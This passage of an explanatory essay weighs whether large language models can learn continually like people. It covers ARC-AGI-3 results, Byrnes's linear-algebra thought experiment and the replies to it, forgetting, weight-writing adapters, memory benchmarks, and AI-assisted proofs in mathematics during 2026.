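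In the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses older material when the record gets long. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% when the test discarded its reasoning after each action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of keeping that reasoning.

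The adapted setup is the fairer comparison with a person, because people also remember what they were thinking a minute ago. But the standard setup bears on Patel's argument, because a model that has only its notes is in much the same position as his saxophone students. GPT-6.2 Astra's 30-point gap between the two setups suggests that its notes still leave out a good deal of what it has learned. Its predecessor already took impressive notes, recording each game in a compact algebra it had made up, with lines like "extend8 to3; retract10 to2".

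Some weaker models also do well when people design a procedure for them. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard with an open model and a single graphics card. The system tested guesses about each game in short bursts and kept files of confirmed rules and rejected ideas, without training any weights on the test games. However, Frieder designed that procedure for this test, and such designs may not work elsewhere. In ARC Prize's early trials, one such design raised Opus 4.6 from zero to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at zero on another. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 in November but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

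The best LLMs can therefore learn some new things from less experience than most people need, but they cost much more. GPT-6 Astra's best standard run cost about $26,000 for 55 games, or $475 each, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game attempted and $5 more for each one completed.

How far this ability extends is less clear. The games have fixed rules and a definite end, and ARC Prize says they don't represent the complexity of the real world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Gary Marcus (2026), a longtime critic of LLMs, called the result impressive but said the key unknown was how robust the ability is. He expected plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks, which fits the results on Epoch's office work.

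### Whether the comparison with children is fair

Defenders of LLMs often reply that evolution serves as a child's pretraining. On this view, a newborn benefits from hundreds of millions of years of experience, while an LLM starts from nothing. Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, partly agrees in the article from MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences. He says that what evolution gives infants has very little to do with language and everything to do with general problems of reasoning and learning.

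But evolution can't have handed down anything like a body of training text. The 27 trillion words would take up roughly 160 terabytes, over 200,000 times as much as the human genome can hold. Genes can't contain the vocabulary of a particular language either, since a baby can learn whichever one it hears. They can pass on a good way of learning, along with some expectations about objects and people. Evolution's role is therefore closer to designing the transformer than to supplying its training text.

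This reply makes LLMs' need for data seem less of a failing, but it also makes a human-like learner seem harder to build, because researchers would have to rediscover what evolution produced. They can supply some of it by hand. An MIT group combined a neural network with a mathematical model of how people pursue goals, and the system succeeded on 98% of a set of tasks based on infant development. Josh Tenenbaum, who is working at MIT towards machines that learn like children, said there was still a long way to go.

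Another reply is that children get far more than words. Yann LeCun has argued that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through the eyes as an LLM gets from text. The visual total is about 115 terabytes, assuming 2 megabytes a second over 16,000 waking hours. By this measure, the 270,000-fold gap disappears. But one moment of vision is usually almost identical to the next, so most of this data adds little, and blind children learn to talk without it.

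Still, seeing what people are talking about helps. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University trained a neural network on 61 hours of video and speech from a camera that one child wore at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months, about 1% of the child's waking time. Given a word and four pictures, the network then picked the right picture 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. So an ordinary neural network can learn some word meanings from very little data if the words are paired with images.

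It may make more sense to compare a trained LLM with an adult than with a child, since both have already done their slowest learning. A company can copy a pretrained model, so how easily it learns the next skill matters more to anyone deciding what to build than how slowly it learned the first ones. By that measure, LLMs do very well at tasks they can learn in one sitting. But unlike an LLM, an adult filing clerk retains what they learn on the job.

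### Physical skill

Robotics is the hardest case for LLMs because nobody has written down most of what it takes to control a body. Toddlers learn it through practice. Karen Adolph and colleagues found in 2012 that 12- to 19-month-olds averaged 2,368 steps and 17 falls per hour of free play. That is a lot of practice, but a child does it within a few months.

Robots have needed much more practice. In 2019 OpenAI taught a robot hand to turn the faces of a Rubik's Cube by giving it the equivalent of 13,000 years in simulation. It succeeded only 20% of the time from the hardest starting positions.

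Newer robots can start from a model already trained on text and images. The model may have learned that dirty plates go in the sink, but the robot still has to learn how to pick one up. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes they had not trained in, so some of this knowledge carries over. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics could learn some new short tasks from as few as 100 demonstrations. A person would usually need only one or two, but 100 demonstrations is still far less training than 13,000 years.

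The preparation remains expensive. By November 2025 Generalist AI had trained a model on 270,000 hours of recorded object handling, about 17 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake. The company was adding 10,000 hours a week, as much as 250 people could record working full time. Robot developers have to pay for almost every hour of recording, whereas LLM developers could use text that people had already written for other reasons.

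A system could qualify as AGI without controlling a robot, because the definition covers intellectual work. But as with physical skill, a developer who wanted recordings of an office's unwritten habits would have to pay for them, one workplace at a time.

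## Whether a language model can learn new concepts after training

If a model could learn each office's habits on the job, developers would not need to pay for recordings of them. LLMs can already use new facts in their context window. Learning new concepts and then using those to learn others is harder, and Byrnes doubts that a model with fixed weights can do it. A 15-year-old may spend twenty years becoming a leading expert in a field, and Byrnes thinks no system of notes could replace those years of learning.

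### Byrnes's argument about imitation

In 2013 DeepMind trained a program called a deep Q network to play Atari games. It has one rule for choosing the next move and another for adjusting its weights after seeing the result. It starts by playing at random and gets better the longer it runs, without copying an expert. This program, AlphaZero and the human brain are Byrnes's main examples of real continual learning.

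Byrnes then imagines a transformer that watches a deep Q network learn *Breakout* over a million steps and learns to predict its next move. The developers then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play on its own. Byrnes expects it to imitate the kind of play it has seen, but not to keep improving for another ten million moves, as the Q network would. To keep improving, the transformer would have to reproduce in its activations (the temporary numbers a network computes as it runs) what the Q network achieved by changing its weights millions of times.

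An ideal imitator that considered every possible program would eventually find the learning rule used by the learner it was imitating, and run it. A real transformer is limited to what a transformer with fixed weights can do. Byrnes argues that the only practical way to find out where a large learning algorithm ends up after millions of steps is to run those steps. He draws the same conclusion about people. An LLM can imitate someone who has never studied category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, and someone who has studied it for a month, but he doesn't think it can imitate the month of learning in a way that would carry over to a field nobody has written about. He also doesn't think training by reward would solve the problem.

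Byrnes accepts that in-context learning can reproduce a few steps of weight changes, and that future LLMs might match what a group of human geniuses could do in one minute. But he imagines sealing Amodei's "country of geniuses" in its data center for the equivalent of a hundred years. People would come out with new sciences and new schools of philosophy, but he thinks LLMs with long context windows and fixed weights would not.

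Several commenters offered counterexamples from research on transformers trained on records of other programs learning. In one experiment, the trained network improved faster than the program it had imitated. Byrnes replied that the program had probably kept improving beyond the part shown in the experiment's graph, so the network could have copied good play without learning how to learn. He compared it to watching a friend take an hour to beat a video game boss, then using the same strategy to do it in five minutes. The commenter agreed that the graph was misleading.

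Another commenter trained a small network to imitate a standard method for choosing among slot machines with unknown odds. The network trained on runs of 50 steps, yet it was still learning successfully at step 100, so it had learned a way of learning that works beyond the length of its training examples. But the method only requires keeping a tally of how often each machine has paid out, which is much simpler than forming a new concept.

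### The linear algebra thought experiment

Byrnes's best-known illustration uses linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors (lists of numbers) and matrices (grids of numbers that transform vectors). Suppose developers train an LLM on data without linear algebra or anything that depends on it. They then put one or more linear algebra textbooks in its context window and ask tricky questions that the books don't answer directly. Could the model answer them and then extend the subject?

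Byrnes firmly predicts that it could not, because the concepts depend on one another. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 3) turns the vector (1, 0) into (2, 0), which points the same way but is twice as long, so (1, 0) is an eigenvector of the matrix. A reader who doesn't know how a matrix acts on a vector can't follow this, and the usual method of finding eigenvectors also requires determinants, another new concept. Most sentences in the textbook explain how one term relates to another when a newcomer understands neither.

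A transformer processes each token through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer can use what the layer below it computed at the current position and at earlier ones, but during this pass nothing goes from a higher layer back to a lower one. If the early layers have to work out what a matrix is, only higher layers can work out matrix multiplication, and only layers above those can work out eigenvectors. Different positions can work on different things in parallel, but that doesn't help with ideas that have to be understood in order. If a subject requires more of these steps than the model has layers, the model can't work it out in one pass. The weights don't change between tokens, so the same limit applies at the next one.

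A person with the same books and a notepad would also be lost on the first day. But her brain changes as she reads, and after a few weeks she can understand sentences that had meant nothing to her. Byrnes thinks this change matters much more than her notes. If she could send the notes back to herself on the first day, she wouldn't be able to understand them either.

He finds some support in how LLMs behave now. They do best on self-contained tasks and work that people have done many times before, and do worse in codebases that have many interrelated parts and appear nowhere on the internet. This fits his theory, but it also fits less drastic explanations, such as too little training on long and unfamiliar material.

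### The reply from written reasoning

Alex, the commenter who argued that AI research now needs few new concepts, agreed that current models would fail the test but disputed that later models must fail it too.

His main point was that the limit on layers applies to one token at a time. When a model reasons in writing, the top layer's output is turned into a token, which is fed into the bottom layer at the next step. A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens can therefore go through a million layers of processing in sequence. The weakness is that a token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 can convey at most about 17 bits, far less information than the thousands of numbers in the layer that produced it.

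Alex argued that the activations a model stores for earlier tokens could make up for some of this, because the model can look them up when it processes later tokens. Suppose the model writes that a matrix is like a machine that stretches and turns arrows. By the period at the end of that sentence, it might have formed a compact representation of the idea, which it could reuse at later tokens without working the idea out again. The stored representation would then serve the same purpose as an updated weight.

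Pretraining may not teach a model to explain new concepts to itself well. But reinforcement learning could reward it for writing explanations that its own early layers can absorb quickly, for trying several analogies, and for detecting when one hasn't worked. Alex conceded that this kind of training is inefficient.

Byrnes answered that the model's written reasoning only makes the textbook longer. The original book presumably already explained that a matrix represents a transformation, and the model's notes are more text of the same kind. He thinks no text could enable a model that had never been trained on linear algebra to understand eigenvectors while processing a single token.

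Another participant questioned how much the stored activations could help. The activations stored at the lowest layers have had hardly any processing. The richer results are stored higher up, where only the higher layers of later tokens can read them. Alex accepted this description, but thought LLMs might still manage by passing ideas along as words.

By the end, Alex was somewhat less confident, though he still thought it plausible that a suitable text would exist for some near-future model. He said the process might be messy and very inefficient, but so was the human development of linear algebra. He and Byrnes still disagreed about whether a good explanation can reduce the number of steps needed to understand something. Byrnes treats that number as more or less set by the subject.

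Alex's argument seems stronger for a single concept. An eigenvector, for example, can be explained as an arrow that the matrix stretches without turning. This explanation uses only familiar words, and a model could apply it without reconstructing the ideas it rests on. GPT-6 Astra did something similar on ARC-AGI-3 when it made up a compact algebra for recording its games and then used it. Research is harder because it may require dozens of new concepts at once, and a one-line summary of each would leave out important exceptions and connections. The games don't test this, because each is built from a few simple rules.

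A change in design might also remove the obstacle. One participant thought it might help a great deal if a transformer's first layer received the last layer's results for the previous token, because complicated ideas would no longer have to pass through single words. Byrnes grants that a network with a large enough memory of this kind could in principle imitate another learner's weight changes, but he believes training would never produce a practical way to do it.

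### Models trained only on old text

Byrnes said that nobody had run his experiment. The closest thing to it so far is the model talkie. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe training it on 260 billion tokens of English from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions published before 1931. Talkie can't be used for the linear algebra test, because mathematicians developed matrices in the 19th century. But its training text was published before anyone had written a program for a digital computer.

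Levine and colleagues gave talkie and smaller models trained on similar old text a standard set of Python programming problems. The models saw a few random Python functions as examples and got 100 attempts at each problem. For comparison, the researchers trained models of the same design on modern web pages, which include code. The old-text models did far worse, though they improved slowly and steadily with size. All their correct answers were either one-line programs, such as one that adds two numbers, or slightly altered copies of an example.

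In the most interesting success, talkie had to write a function to decode a message, given the function that encodes it by moving every letter five places forward in the alphabet. It copied the encoding function and changed one plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that the model understands inverse functions. It may, but people were using ciphers long before 1931, so the training text probably contained the idea of undoing one, and the model only had to work out where to apply it in an unfamiliar notation.

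This result fits Byrnes's prediction but is only weak evidence for it. Training talkie's 13 billion weights took about 2 × 10²² operations, by the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, which is roughly a fifteenth of GPT-3's total. Errors in machine-read scans further limited what talkie learned. In a separate test, models trained on raw scans learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on text transcribed by people, and simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Talkie was also given a few examples and no textbook, and it had no training in long written reasoning, which Alex's reply depends on. A model of Fable 5.2's quality with the same gap in its knowledge would be a much better test.

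Building one would be difficult, partly because there is much less old text, although Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Later knowledge also gets into the training data through misdated books and modern introductions to old ones. Despite a filter meant to catch this, talkie learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany after World War II. A similar leak would invalidate the linear algebra test, because a few pages on matrices could supply the concepts the model was supposed to lack.

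*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests whether text from after a model's cutoff has leaked into its training data. It uses 2,344 events from between 1700 and 2025, measuring the probability each model assigns to a description of the event and whether the model can answer a question about it. The probability should be lower for events after the cutoff, and it was, although it began to fall shortly before. A correct answer about a later event suggests a leak, and even a correct answer about an earlier one may come from a modern account in the training data.

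Researchers can avoid the problem of old text by inventing new knowledge for modern models to learn. In *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), experts wrote or collected 500 sets of material that models were unlikely to have seen, including the laws of a fictional country and the syntax of a new programming language. The sets average about 10,000 tokens. The models had the material in their context window and had to use it for tasks such as deciding a legal case or writing a program. The best of ten models, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the tasks. The one model tested without the material solved less than 1%. All ten did worse on tasks that required working out a law from experimental data or reasoning about a simulated environment, averaging 11.8%.

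Many of the failures behind these low scores could come from overlooking an instruction rather than failing to understand a new concept. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced the requirements used in marking and found that the tasks or their material stated 71.6% of them outright. The average task has about 17 requirements, and a model that met each one 92% of the time would meet all 17 only about 24% of the time. GPT-5.1 is also more than a year old.

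### Why new training erases old skills

Byrnes's argument applies to models whose weights stay fixed, so one way around it is to keep training them. The traditional objection is that neural networks forget old skills when they learn new ones.

Suppose a tiny network multiplies each of its two inputs by a weight and adds the results. Its old task is to answer 2 when the inputs are (1, 1), which it does with the weights (1, 1). A new task requires it to answer 3 when the inputs are (1, 0). The second weight has no effect on that answer, so training changes only the first, from 1 to 3. The network now gets the new task right, but on the old one it answers 3 + 1 = 4 instead of 2.

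The model didn't have to forget, because the weights (3, −1) would handle both tasks. But training on the new task alone doesn't push the second weight toward −1. If the developer mixes in some old examples, the penalty for getting them wrong pushes the weights toward (3, −1). The brain may do something similar. On one theory, the hippocampus stores new experiences quickly and replays them to the cortex, which learns them gradually alongside older ones.

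How badly large models forget is disputed. Transformer reports that forgetting is as inevitable in modern LLMs as it was in the tiny networks of 35 years ago, and may get worse with size. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues more convincingly that size and pretraining both reduce forgetting. A bigger network has more weights that old tasks hardly use, so it can learn a new task with those. Developers also train LLMs in several very different stages, which would not work if each stage erased what the model learned in the one before. Retraining only the last layers can often recover skills that seem lost.

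According to the essay, the greater weakness of LLMs is that they don't build on what they have learned as well as people do. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts finds the next one easier, and it may improve her grasp of the earlier ones. An LLM has trained on far more tasks than she has, but it doesn't learn an entirely new field as efficiently or reliably as one might then expect. This is close to Byrnes's complaint. But the essay adds that LLMs may be able to produce new insights without learning as efficiently as a mathematician.

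Some companies already retrain their models frequently. Cursor has updated its coding model using users' sessions as often as every five hours. This works fairly well for code, because the company can see whether a programmer kept a change. In many other jobs, it isn't clear which parts of a session the model should learn from. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that a system with human-level learning would have to gather its own training data from new experiences and work out for itself what problem it was solving.

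Google has tried building faster learning into the model's design. Its Titans system adds a small memory network that changes its weights when the input is surprising, while the main model stays fixed. A later design, Nested Learning, has some layers that change quickly and others slowly. Ali Behrouz, its lead author, doubted that it would be enough for continual learning, and Liu thought it probably just made the model forget a little less.

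### Networks that write weight updates

Instead of retraining the whole model, developers often add a small set of new weights, called a LoRA adapter, and leave the original ones alone. Where the model has a large grid of weights W, the adapter adds the product of two thin grids:

W′ = W + αBA

The number α sets the strength of the change. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, the adapter has 65,536, or about 0.4% as many.

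An adapter can hold the contents of a document. The usual way to make one is context distillation. The model answers questions with the document in its context window, and the developer trains an adapter so that the model gives the same answers without the document. This takes a new round of training for every document. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, trained a second network to do it in one step. The second network takes in the LLM's activations as it reads a document and directly produces the A and B grids for each layer. Over many documents c and questions x, training minimizes

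KL( p(y | x, c; θ) ‖ p(y | x; θ + H(c)) )

θ is the LLM's original weights, H(c) is the adapter that the second network makes from the document, and y is an answer. KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, so the penalty is zero when the LLM with the adapter gives each answer the same probability as it would with the document in its prompt.

Making an adapter takes less than a second. In one test, the LLM had to recall a four-digit number from a document filled with irrelevant text. The second network had trained on passages of at most 256 tokens, but recall remained almost perfect for documents of up to about 40,000 tokens, five times the LLM's own context window. On a standard reading test, the LLM's score with an adapter was 82.5% of its score with the passage in its context window.

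Newer versions work better or on a larger scale. The method in *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) beat earlier networks of this kind at answering questions about documents, but still did worse than a model with the full text in its context window. *Internalizer* (2026) describes adapters for a version of DeepSeek with 284 billion weights, about twenty times as many as the largest model previously used for this. Given the true text so far, the adapted model predicted the next token of a new document correctly 84.9% of the time, about 22 percentage points better than without the adapter. This shows that it can store text, but its developers had not yet tested it on real tasks. *vSFT* (2026) applies the idea to corrections, changing an agent's weights in response to what a supervisor tells it. Of these methods, it is the most similar to a manager explaining to the clerk why an invoice belongs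 in the red folder.

When a commenter suggested Doc-to-LoRA as an answer to Byrnes's argument, Byrnes said it didn't count as real continual learning. The training method partly supports him, because the adapter is trained to match what the LLM does with the document in its context window. If the LLM can't understand a linear algebra textbook in its context window, a perfect adapter would reproduce that failure.

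But a developer could teach the LLM one chapter at a time. The LLM might learn the first chapter in context, and then be trained to store it in an adapter. With the basic concepts in its weights, it could start the second chapter without using its early layers to work out what a matrix is. Each chapter would need only a few new steps, so the limit on layers would matter much less. Commenters proposed schemes of this kind, in which a model learns something in context, trains on it and repeats the process.

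Byrnes accepts that such a scheme would be a real learning algorithm, because it changes the weights. But he doesn't expect LLMs to come up with useful new concepts on their own and train them into their weights. A commenter pointed to a recent AI system for mathematics as evidence that they might. Byrnes objected that the system relied on a computer program to check its proofs, whereas people did mathematics for centuries without one, but he added that time would tell. Accepting that weight changes can produce real learning limits his case against extending LLMs. If his argument about imitation is right, it rules out an AGI that learns only through its context window, but not one that starts from a trained LLM and keeps changing its weights.

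### Notes and retrieval

Most current products don't change the model's weights and instead rely on saved notes or documents. For each task, software finds the relevant passages and copies them into the context window. Byrnes compares this to giving a man from 30,000 BC a searchable library of a thousand textbooks and asking him to invent a cheaper laser scanner. He could immediately find the rule on safe laser exposure but wouldn't know what a laser was.

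An office assistant rarely faces anything that unfamiliar, and notes do help with ordinary work. *SCLATE* (2026) tested ten models over 346 rounds of work and found that every memory setup beat having no memory. But adding a specialized memory system to an agent that already kept notes lowered the score in 11 of 50 cases.

Notes can also make an agent's work worse when it applies them to the wrong kind of task. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, had an agent repair code and save useful instructions as it worked. When it used one shared memory for every kind of task, it did slightly worse on average than an agent that never updated its memory. When it retrieved only instructions from the same kind of task, it did better than both. An office would have the same problem if its assistant applied the rule about lawyers' letters to a lawyer's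 catering invoice.

### What the 2026 benchmarks found

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests whether LLM systems improve with experience in six kinds of work, including software engineering, sales forecasting and predicting disease outbreaks. In one task, the system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The column names are obscure, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The system can make up to 15 lookups per question and scores higher the fewer it needs, so it benefits from remembering what earlier questions revealed. Halfway through, the database changes and some of what the system has learned becomes wrong.

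A strong model might do well at this without learning anything, so Asawa and colleagues also run each system with its memory wiped before every question. They report the share of the possible improvement that experience delivers:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, out of a maximum of 1, improves by 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, a gain of 25%. The best system in the study did about that well.

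| Memory method | Model | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Automatic retrieval (Mem0) | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Full history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Full history in context | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% | $49.60 |
| Model's own notes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
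| Growing playbook (ACE) | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Model's own notes | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |
| Full history in context | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | $15.20 |

Keeping the whole history in the context window worked at least as well as the specialized memory systems, and the most expensive of those was one of the least effective. This supports Lambert's view that more context will help a lot. The exact ranking is less certain because the margins of error are several points wide. An undated public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, lists a gain of 15.6% for GPT-5.4 with its own notes, twice the figure in the paper.

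The systems often formed a wrong belief early and kept it despite feedback, or relied too much on the most recent cases. They learned the most in sales forecasting and in tracking which radio channels were in use. They learned almost nothing in a task about disease studies, even though experts had confirmed that there was a pattern to find. Misleading correlations seemed to hinder learning in that task.

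The models in the table came out between February and April 2026, before the steep rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores, so Fable 5.2 would probably do better. Asawa and colleagues didn't test any method that changes the weights, and their longest tasks involve tens of cases, not months of work. Their tasks are also more relevant to the example of the clerk than to that of the linear algebra student, because a system can learn that some prices are in cents without learning a new concept.

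Other benchmarks from 2026 more closely resemble a whole job or research. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) covers 89 professional roles with 120 series of five assignments, where knowledge from one assignment helps with later ones. AgentCL, by Yiheng Shu and colleagues, arranges tasks in coding, research and language reasoning to test an agent's memory and whether it can combine what it learned in separate tasks. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) describes AgentCL and introduces a test for AI agents that do machine-learning research. Each agent works through a sequence of projects on a fixed budget, forming hypotheses, running code and choosing a final solution. The researchers measure whether earlier projects change where the agent starts, what it tries and how well it does. Patel thinks an automated researcher would lack this kind of improvement.

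## What language models have discovered so far

Patel's argument implies that AI systems without a child's learning abilities should have trouble making deep discoveries. For a while, the evidence supported this. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the best model scored 6 out of 10 on a set of research problems it had not seen, below the level of top mathematicians. An earlier article in Nature reported that models could write proofs of at most three or four pages.

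Then LLMs began solving famous problems. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) lists a million-dollar prize problem about fluid flow, solved in September, 706 significant results that OpenAI released at once in October, and the Riemann hypothesis, solved in November. There is no comparable public record of discoveries by AI in AI research, although AI now does a great deal of the work in that field.

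### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about how regularly prime numbers occur. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that the zeros of a certain function, apart from some that are easy to locate, all lie on the line where the real part of the input is ½. Each of these zeros adds a ripple to the count of primes up to x, of size roughly x^β, where β is the zero's real part. If x is a trillion, a zero on the line adds a ripple of about a million, while a zero with real part 0.6 would add one of about 16 million. The hypothesis implies that the count of primes stays close to its expected value.

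On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He had been preparing for the problem since he was a student. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account of the work. Alpöge saw that two quite different ideas could be combined in a simplified version of the problem, and he steered the search toward a similar situation in the real one. He wrote that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line".

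One of Claude's suggestions illustrates this. The proof descends from an argument by Sergei Stepanov, who worked on a version of the hypothesis with polynomials in place of whole numbers. His method limits how many points can have some property by finding a polynomial that is zero at all of them. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, so there can be at most 1,000 points. If the polynomial has a tenfold zero at each point, there can be at most 100. Repeated zeros therefore give a much stronger limit, but finding them involves differentiation, and whole numbers can't be differentiated. Alpöge and Claude looked for a substitute for differentiation in theta lifts, which carry highly symmetric functions from one mathematical setting to another. Claude proposed chaining about √X of them for a sum over the primes up to X, or about a thousand lifts if X is a million. Alpöge expected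 this to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three stages:

1. The chains of theta lifts show that certain sums over primes never rise much above √x throughout long stretches of numbers, such as from 10,000 to a million.
2. A zero to the right of the line would eventually push the sums above that limit, so there are none.
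3. Zeros come in mirror-image pairs around the line, so a zero at 0.4 would need a partner at 0.6. With none on the right, there are none on the left either.

Nearly all the difficulty is in the first stage.

Other people's work and other AI systems also contributed. Alpöge's timeline begins on October 6 with a related result from OpenAI and ends on November 16. In August, an Anthropic employee had asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but Anthropic (2026) reported that it had made progress on a related problem, drawing on decades of research by mathematicians. The known minimum proportion of zeros on the critical line rose from 41.6% to 67.2%. That week, Scientific American reported that the hypothesis itself was no closer to being solved.

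A person might also have proved the result without AI. Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a separate draft proof of more than 900 pages and shown it to other mathematicians months earlier. According to Mowshowitz, Masullo says the draft is far from ready and has several problems.

Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Mathematicians certified it within a day. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), experts had already vetted a formal statement of the hypothesis in Lean's standard library, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several checking programs written in different languages accepted the proof. Two of those programs come with proofs that they can't accept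 a false proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that one independent checker checked the whole proof in 28 minutes.

The work took about six weeks, long enough for learning on the job to matter. Alpöge was there throughout and could remember what had failed, so the project doesn't prove that Claude could have done it alone. But by the end Claude was working in areas where Alpöge had little expertise, which makes it hard to argue that he was doing all the learning. Mathematics also suits a system that relies on notes, because the next session can use a proved result without knowing how anyone found it. Patel's example of a skill that notes can't pass on is playing the saxophone, which is very different.

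### A sphere that cannot be smoothed

Two weeks later, OpenAI posted six papers that disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture was that any smooth four-dimensional space that matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly, without creases. An internal OpenAI model found spaces that match the sphere continuously but not smoothly.

To show that two spaces differ, mathematicians often calculate an invariant, a quantity that is the same for any two spaces that match smoothly. If the ordinary sphere and the new space have different values, they can't match smoothly. OpenAI's papers reach the result in two ways. One uses monopoles, which are solutions to equations from physics. The other uses "lasagna modules", which record how surfaces can sit inside a four-dimensional space. Small balls interrupt the surfaces, and each ball carries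 algebraic information about the loops where the surfaces meet it.

Kim Morrison had defined lasagna modules with Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026), Morrison was delighted that this route follows a research program Morrison had helped develop. People therefore supplied the main tool and the reason to think it might work, and the model carried the program through. It is harder to tell how much anyone at OpenAI guided the model, because the papers list only "OpenAI" as their author, according to *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (Go Check Yourself, 2026).

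The monopole route has a Lean proof, which a public build accepted for one counterexample. One is enough to disprove the conjecture, but the papers also conclude that there are infinitely many such spheres. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains the difference. The lasagna route has no Lean proof yet. Morrison joked that it might therefore be nonsense, and invited readers to try formalizing it with their own AIs.

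### New concepts or new combinations

In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao told Patel that mathematicians value problems like the Riemann hypothesis because solving one should require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, the proof required no new kind of mathematics, so it seems to have needed only a new connection.

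Zador, a neuroscientist, compared the Riemann proof with four other proofs written in Lean. He used software to sort the steps of each proof into 35 fields of mathematics and count how often a step in one field relied on a step in another. The Riemann proof's steps were spread across the equivalent of 12 fields, and 29% of the links between steps crossed from one field to another. Both figures were the highest of the five proofs. Zador compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching much further than a person could.

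The map is suggestive, but Zador points out that he is not a mathematician and that software assigned the fields from file names and the names of results. A sprawling first draft may also pass through fields that the argument doesn't need. Alpöge expected huge simplifications, and on November 25 a version appeared with only 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 the length of the original. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirms that this version is correct too. Zador's comparison is worth repeating on it.

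Nobody has yet understood the Riemann proof well enough to be sure it contains no new concept. Williams thinks its length and rough state make it impossible to say whether it has ideas that will help elsewhere. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true". In July, Buzzard had told Fortune (2026) that understanding something means making it fit in your brain so well that you could work it out again. For example, anyone who knows that two odd numbers have an odd product can reject four million as the answer to 131 × 137 without multiplying.

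Other AI proofs have been easier to learn from. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that by October, experts had worked through an AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, and that one mathematician called its implications "staggering". Earlier, in May, an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reports that a week later, people adapted its central technique to disprove another major conjecture. An idea that other researchers can reuse that quickly has become part of mathematics, whether or not anyone calls it a concept.

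Physics World describes another Erdős problem, which people had worked on for 60 years. They had all started from Erdős's probabilistic framing. An LLM used a different starting point and found a proof less than a page long. Earlier LLM solutions to Erdős problems had used standard techniques.

In 2025 it was still reasonable to say that LLMs had discovered nothing important. That March, Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, argued that they resembled excellent students, who answer known questions well but don't ask new ones. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, then had to withdraw the claim because the model had only found solutions that were already published. The results of 2026 refute the broad criticism that LLMs discover nothing important. Wolf's narrower point that they don't ask new questions holds up better,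 since people posed all the famous problems that LLMs have solved. The August result is a partial exception, because Anthropic had asked for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and got progress on a related question.

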